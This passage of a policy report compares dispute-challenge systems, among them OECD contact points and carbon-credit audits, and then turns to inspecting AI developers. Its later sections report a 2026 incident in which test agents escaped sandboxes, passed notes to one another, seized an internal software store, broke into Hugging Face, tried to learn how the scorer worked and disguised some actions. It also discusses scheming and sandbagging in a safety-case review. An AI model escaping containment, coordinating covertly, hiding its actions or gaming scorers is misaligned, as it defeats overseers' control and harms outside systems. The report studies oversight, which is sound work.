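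Drug petitions support the earlier proposal that filing a challenge shouldn't automatically delay a release. The FDA's unused power also suggests that adjudicators should screen challenges on their evidence, because they will rarely be able to prove why a challenger filed.

### OECD contact points: few cases end in agreement

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines on how multinational companies should behave. The 52 governments that have signed up must each run a National Contact Point, where any interested person or organisation can complain that a company hasn't followed the guidelines. The contact point decides whether to accept the case, offers to mediate, and publishes a final statement, but it can't fine anyone or order compensation.

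Complaints to the OECD's National Contact Points are one of the closest existing parallels to a challenge over an AI safety framework, because complainants don't have to be victims and the standard is a published text. The contact points may soon hear some of the same disputes. The OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026, and *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) expects the contact points' role in AI cases to keep evolving.

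Contact points received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58. They closed 56 cases in the same year:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Closed in 2025 | 56 |
| Not accepted | 26 |
| Accepted and concluded | 30 |
| Went to mediation | 12 |
| Ended in an agreement | 7 |
| Contact point ruled on whether the company had followed the guidelines | 7 |

The mediation figure is calculated from the OECD's percentages. The OECD also reports that a quarter of mediated cases led to agreement, which would be three cases, so the other four agreements were presumably reached in other ways.

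The 56 closed cases produced seven agreements, or about one in eight. An agreement doesn't necessarily provide a remedy for the people harmed. In 2018, four of the 11 mediated cases reached some kind of agreement, but OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted only two complaints from NGOs that resulted in remedy. An earlier review of 250 complaints since 2000, described in SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*, found that the vast majority of accepted cases had neither helped the victims nor changed the company's behaviour.

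One reason is that companies can refuse to take part. In 2025, the company declined mediation in 39% of the cases that ended without agreement, down from 59% in 2024 and 64% in 2023. But greater participation hasn't produced more agreements. The share of mediations that succeeded fell from 73% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Companies that used to refuse may now be taking part with little intention of settling, though there are so few mediations each year that the fall could also be partly chance.

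Cases are also slow, taking an average of 29 months in 2025 against a recommended 12 to 14. The Dutch contact point received a complaint about Uber in April 2021 and published its findings in May 2025. It found that Uber had failed to follow the guidelines in three ways, including in how it blocked drivers' accounts, which carries risks from automated decisions.

Contact points do little follow-up. They planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported on recommendations in only six. Companies had followed all the recommendations in two of those cases and none in another two. In the other two, the contact point passed on the parties' views without reaching a conclusion.

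OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) mainly blames the voluntary nature of the standards and calls for binding regulation. OECD Watch campaigns for such regulation, so its conclusion is unsurprising, but the refusals and weak follow-up also point to that conclusion.

These statistics also show the selection problem. Contact points accepted 86% of the closed cases brought by NGOs but only 39% of those brought by individuals. Individuals filed 71% of new complaints in 2025, up from 23% in 2024, so the overall acceptance rate may well fall further even if the contact points don't change their standards.

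All seven rulings in 2025 went against the company, but this doesn't show that contact points are biased or how often they wrongly condemn a company. Contact points mostly rule when a company has refused to take part or the parties couldn't agree, and many never rule on compliance. Companies with a good defence may have settled or had the complaint rejected early.

### Carbon credits: outsiders redo the sums

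A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide removed or kept out of the atmosphere. Forest protection projects can earn credits for preventing tree-cutting, and companies buy these credits to offset their own emissions. The number of credits depends on a baseline, which is an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project. If the baseline is 1,000 hectares and 400 disappear, the project gets credit for saving 600. If only 500 would have disappeared without the project, it saved 100, and five-sixths of the credited forest would have survived anyway.

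Under the rules of Verra, the nonprofit that runs the largest registry of such credits, project developers used to calculate their own baselines, and accredited auditors hired by the developers then approved them. Because the project documents and satellite records of forest loss were public, outsiders could repeat the calculation without permission.

In a 2020 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Thales West and colleagues tested the official deforestation baselines of 12 carbon-offset projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project, they combined similar unprotected areas into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its forest loss before the project matched that of the project area. They used the control's later losses to estimate what would have happened without the project. The official baselines were consistently higher than the deforestation in the controls.

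In a 2023 paper in *Science*, West and a larger team applied the method to 26 projects in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough information, only about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions.

Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Conservation Biology* in 2022. They matched small plots inside 40 projects with similar plots outside, and found that deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects during their first five years. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because a project can save some forest and still claim to have saved far more. But the difference shows how much the results depend on the choice of projects and comparison areas.

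The dispute became widely known in January 2023, when the *Guardian*, *Die Zeit* and the reporting group SourceMaterial used this research to report that more than 90% of Verra's rainforest credits were probably worthless. Verra rejected the figure, arguing that synthetic controls miss local causes of deforestation, such as a new road, so the comparison areas weren't truly comparable. Some forest scientists later made similar criticisms of the *Science* article.

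In November 2023 Verra published a new method under which developers no longer set their own baselines. Verra now starts from deforestation across a whole region and assigns each project a share according to the risk to its forest. This addresses the critics' main complaint, but Verra had started the revision before the newspapers published, so their reporting can't have been the only cause.

Nobody with authority over both sides ever ruled on who was right about the older credits. The critics had public data and a respectable method, but they still depended on journalists to get an answer. A buyer who wanted to know whether a particular credit was sound had to choose between trusting the auditor's approval and trusting a statistical model.

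Claims about how AI models behave could produce the same stalemate. An outsider who repeats a developer's safety test with different prompts or scoring may get a very different result, and both sides can defend their choices. Setting a decision rule in advance would avoid much of this.

### Eleven systems compared

The table compares these three precedents with the systems from earlier sections. A dash means that no usable measurement seems to exist.

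| System | Coverage | Wrongful dismissals | Wrongful findings | Speed | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | — | — | — | Six years of failures before Entrust's removal | Google can be both complainant and judge |
| Short sellers | — | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Weak: a false allegation can pay |
| Advertising (NAD) | — | — | — | 15 business days to answer | Rivals file most cases, but pay a fee |
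| Water pollution suits | Countable from public reports | — | — | 60 days' notice, then a court case | Fines go to the Treasury |
| Default-swap committees | — | — | — | 57% within 30 days | Members may hold the contracts; no proven abuse |
| UMA | — | — | — | — | Disputed: voters accused of deciding their own bets |
| Patent review | — | Appeals give a hint | Appeals give a hint | About 18 months | Repeat petitions are common |
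| Procurement protests | — | — | — | 100 days at most | Filing can suspend a contract |
| Drug petitions | — | — | — | 150-day limit, mostly met | Weak: filing could delay a rival |
| OECD contact points | — | — | — | 29 months on average | Companies can decline to take part |
| Carbon credits | Some projects re-analysed | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Developers hired the auditors |

The three columns on accuracy are almost empty. Together these systems have handled thousands of disputes, and several publish detailed annual statistics, but hardly anyone has checked how often the rulings are right or how many breaches go unchallenged. For pollution, it would be fairly easy to count unchallenged breaches from polluters' public reports, but only the breaches they admit to.

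These procedures can be compared mostly on speed and abuse. Procurement protests and drug petitions have legal deadlines, and their adjudicators nearly always meet them. The OECD's timeline is only indicative, and contact points take about twice as long as it recommends. The swap committees decide quickly without a strict deadline, probably because the whole market is waiting for the answer.

Challenge procedures seem most open to abuse when challengers can gain before a ruling or without one, as with drug petitions, short selling and protests that suspend a contract.

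Organizations also answer challenges more reliably when silence carries a penalty, as it does for advertisers and certificate authorities. A company that declines OECD mediation risks only a critical statement, and many evidently find that tolerable.

The table can't show that firm deadlines, the absence of a reward for filing, or a penalty for silence causes better results, though each is sensible for other reasons. It covers only eleven systems, chosen because they resemble some part of a challenge procedure and have left good records. Their features also tend to occur together. The systems with firm deadlines, for example, tend to have legal powers and a steady budget as well, so any of the three could explain their speed.

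The disputes also differ in complexity. A procurement protest concerns one contract, and the agency has the file. An OECD complaint may concern working conditions in several countries and require finding witnesses and translating documents, so it would take longer under any rules. Legislators may also set tight deadlines where they expect disputes to be simple, in which case simplicity explains both the tight deadlines and the fast decisions.

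Changes within a single system are somewhat better evidence, because the type of dispute stays roughly the same. Petitions for patent review fell sharply after the patent office began refusing more of them, and drug petitions fell around the time of the FDA's guidance. But other things also changed in those years and may have contributed to the declines.

A regulator that starts a challenge procedure for AI could collect better evidence of its reliability at little cost. For instance, it could randomly assign incoming challenges to a four-week or an eight-week timetable, and have a second panel decide a sample from each group again without seeing the first ruling. With perhaps a few dozen challenges a year, the regulator would need several years to detect anything but a large difference in accuracy between the two timetables.

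## What public records cannot reach, and how challenges combine with inside access

Even a panel that never made a mistake could rule only on what outsiders bring to it, and outsiders can't challenge what they can't see. A critic of relying on public records could argue as follows:

1. The most dangerous things a developer does may happen inside the company, for example while it trains a model, tests one it hasn't released or protects its models from theft.
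2. Outsiders find out about these things only if the developer tells them.
3. The developer chooses what to publish, and readers can't tell whether it left out bad results.
4. A challenge procedure would therefore catch faulty paperwork and miss the real danger, and developers that win their cases would look safer than they are.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good test of this argument because Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have all published accounts of it.

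### What outsiders knew about the break-in, and when

OpenAI ran two of its models as agents in sandboxes to test how well they could hack, but the agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the hacking, was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so outsiders had no release to examine.

The events inside OpenAI in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which appeared on 26 August.

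| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to reach blocked files and start leaving one another notes | Nothing |
| 26 May | Agents have found a way onto the internet, and around this time a team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop | Nothing |
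| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software store, shut it down, add protections and restart the hacking tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | OpenAI hasn't noticed | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and contacts Hugging Face | On 21 July, OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

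Outsiders had at most a general clue. OpenAI had acknowledged in February, in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, that it monitored internal use of its Codex models only after the fact. A challenger could have asked whether OpenAI had fixed this, but nobody could have worked out from the system card that agents were passing notes.

The incident therefore strongly supports the critic's claim that dangerous conduct can happen out of sight. It is also an exception to the claim that outsiders depend on the developer to tell them, because Hugging Face published first. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. A victim can create a public record that the developer doesn't control. But no victim outside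 OpenAI noticed and spoke up about the events of May and June, and the public learned of them only in August.

Access alone wouldn't have been enough either, because an inspector would have had to notice something that OpenAI's own leaders missed. OpenAI's staff could see far more than any outsider, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't grasp that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

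### Six days inside OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Drawing on Hugging Face's account, Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning and concluded instead that most seemed to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, but OpenAI had the best evidence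 of why they did it.

OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises and later invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It also set the limits:

- **Dates.** The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The events of May were excluded.
- **Subject.** OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, and the investigators didn't check the claims in its technical report.
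- **Publication.** OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what happened in May. OpenAI has little reason to invent missed warnings, so the ones it admitted to are probably real, but no independent party has checked whether there were others.

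The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Zhao and colleagues' point about incomplete logs therefore applies to inspectors too, who need at least some records that the system under inspection can't alter.

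METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

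### What auditors could learn

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify developers' safety claims regularly, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that published information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, shows whether the results apply more widely, or reveals whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings. They also think some of the missing details should stay confidential and would take an expert to interpret.

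They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
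| 3 | Broader conclusions that take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | A finding that the company did not deceive the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The difference between the first two levels would have mattered at OpenAI, because an auditor who examined only GPT-5.6 Sol might never have looked at the software store through which the agents escaped. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company for this reason, including its computing systems, internal use of models and decision-making. Auditors would need staff interviews and records of training and governance to do this.

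No audit feasible today could rule out serious deception by the company, so an audit report is only evidence and can be wrong. Several people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain work from it, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. This is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't undermine the proposal's account of what public documents omit.

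### How far expert readers got without access

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested how much outsiders can learn from a developer's published argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they reviewed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued in it that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

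DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it could hide its actions as effectively as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers worked from the published safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and the model card. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the work for three months.

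They found serious gaps. They had to choose their own threshold for "severe harm" ($1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties) because DeepMind hadn't defined the term. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike crash is good evidence that one ordinary change can do enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its losses fall below the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so neither shows how easily a model could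 do such damage deliberately without someone stopping it.

Some questions they couldn't settle at all:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model, or wrote it only as research
- whether the missing analyses of hazards and risks existed
- which Google staff would use the model internally, and who would oversee them
- whether the model had deliberately done badly on the tests

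Someone at DeepMind could probably have answered the first three in an email. The last is hard even for people with full access.

The review partly answers the critic's point about selective publication. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether evidence was missing or merely unpublished, but they could show that the published evidence didn't support the claim. In a challenge, an adverse inference would put pressure on the developer to supply any unpublished evidence. But the review took about four person-months, too much work for the five business days that a fast challenge before release would allow. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair if DeepMind meant it only as research.

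### What a compliance review would make public

An inside review can answer questions that Barrett's team could not, but outsiders benefit only from what the reviewer publishes. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, the kind of claim that challengers dispute. The reviewer might read policies and internal reports, interview staff, or inspect code and monitoring systems. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

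The paper sets out several options for disclosure, and they differ greatly in how much they would help a challenger.

| What the company discloses | What a challenger could do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| That a review took place | Ask the reviewer to confirm it |
| A summary report | Compare the overall result with the system card and known incidents |
| A detailed report with follow-up actions | Dispute individual findings, and check later whether the company acted on them |

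A company can also disclose more to some groups than to others. Under the paper's "minimalist" approach, the public learns only that a review happened. Under the "more ambitious" approach, it also learns the overall result. Even under the "comprehensive" approach, the public gets only a summary, while important stakeholders see the details in private. A summary would be enough for a challenger only if it listed each commitment the reviewer checked, the version of the framework and the verdict.

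Companies have reasons to be careful about giving third parties inside access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But a list of verdicts is much less sensitive than the evidence behind them.

### Inspectors who need the developer's permission

The critic is right that regulators need inspections as well as challenges. But relying on inspections alone would be a mistake, because a developer that chooses, pays or admits its inspectors can influence what they report.

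Wijk and colleagues wrote that while drafting their report they were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and the report does not flatter OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. If investigators this careful feel such pressure, less careful ones may give in to it.

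Inspection has expanded quickly since then, but only voluntarily. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

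METR began work at Anthropic in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

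| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
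| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction limits its conclusions |

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also often approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement is one source for the restrictions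 on Apollo.

Interviews are also less useful if staff are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the dismissals were for violating its rules on sensitive information, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

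Anthropic's terms for METR are better, but its other arrangements are less independent. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

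As with carbon credits, outsiders can dispute an auditor's approval only if they can see the evidence behind it. If an AI auditor approves a weak safeguard and publishes only its approval, nobody outside can find the mistake.

### Three ways to combine challenges and inspections

If a challenge based on public documents raises a serious doubt but can't settle it, the adjudicator could order an inspection. The adjudicator, not the developer, should choose the inspector and write the question, and a levy on all developers should pay for the work. In the invented case of the late hacking test, the question might be "On what date did the outside firm finish?" The inspector would publish the answer or explain why there isn't one. With a narrow question, the inspection might take days instead of months, and the developer would expose only a few records.

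The adjudicator should also set the period the inspection covers. If someone had challenged a claim by OpenAI that its internal safeguards met its framework, an adjudicator could have extended the inspection back to May, when the agents started leaving notes.

A triggered inspection still depends on a public sign of trouble, so a regulator needs random inspections too. In an invented example, developers commit 100 breaches in a year, 30 of them leave a public trace, and challengers prove half of those. Inspectors also examine a random fifth of all projects and detect 80% of the breaches there. They would find about 14 of the 85 breaches that challengers missed, bringing the total found to 29. Inspecting half of all projects would raise it to 49. When most breaches leave no trace, adding inspections will help more than improving challenges.

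**A neutral expert could read a confidential annex.** The developer would answer the challenge in public, put the sensitive evidence in the annex and publish the annex's hash. The adjudicator would appoint the expert, who would read the annex and answer written questions from both sides. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers disclose that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

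The expert could read the annex on the developer's premises to reduce the risk of leaks. The challenger still couldn't check whether the expert had understood it, so a second expert should recheck a random sample of annexes.

**Anyone could dispute a published audit finding.** An auditor's statement that a developer followed its framework is much like a compliance claim, and the same procedure could test it. The auditor would have to specify everything an auditable claim needs and list any records the developer refused to show. A challenger could then point to a public document that contradicts the finding, or a commitment the auditor never checked.

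Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings should lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold. Outsiders could often check whether those assumptions still hold. For example, if a developer cites an audit of one model as evidence about a later one, the release dates alone would show the problem.

The adjudicator could also rule on redactions. METR can publicly object to Anthropic's redactions, but readers then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the text. A neutral expert could read the redacted passage and decide whether it fits one of the agreed reasons for secrecy.

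All three designs need a law that lets inspectors in even when the developer objects. The White House accord doesn't provide one. Under California's law, a developer could simply report that no outside evaluators took part. An audit duty would have to give the auditor a right of entry and require publication of the findings. Otherwise, a developer could meet the duty with the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe.

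The Midas Project's challenge over GPT-5.3-Codex would justify a narrow inspection. The inspector would look for pre-release records showing whether OpenAI meant the safeguards to depend on long-range autonomy, and what its experts concluded about the model's autonomy. OpenAI could keep the test details in a confidential annex, but the inspector's findings should be public so that Midas could dispute them.
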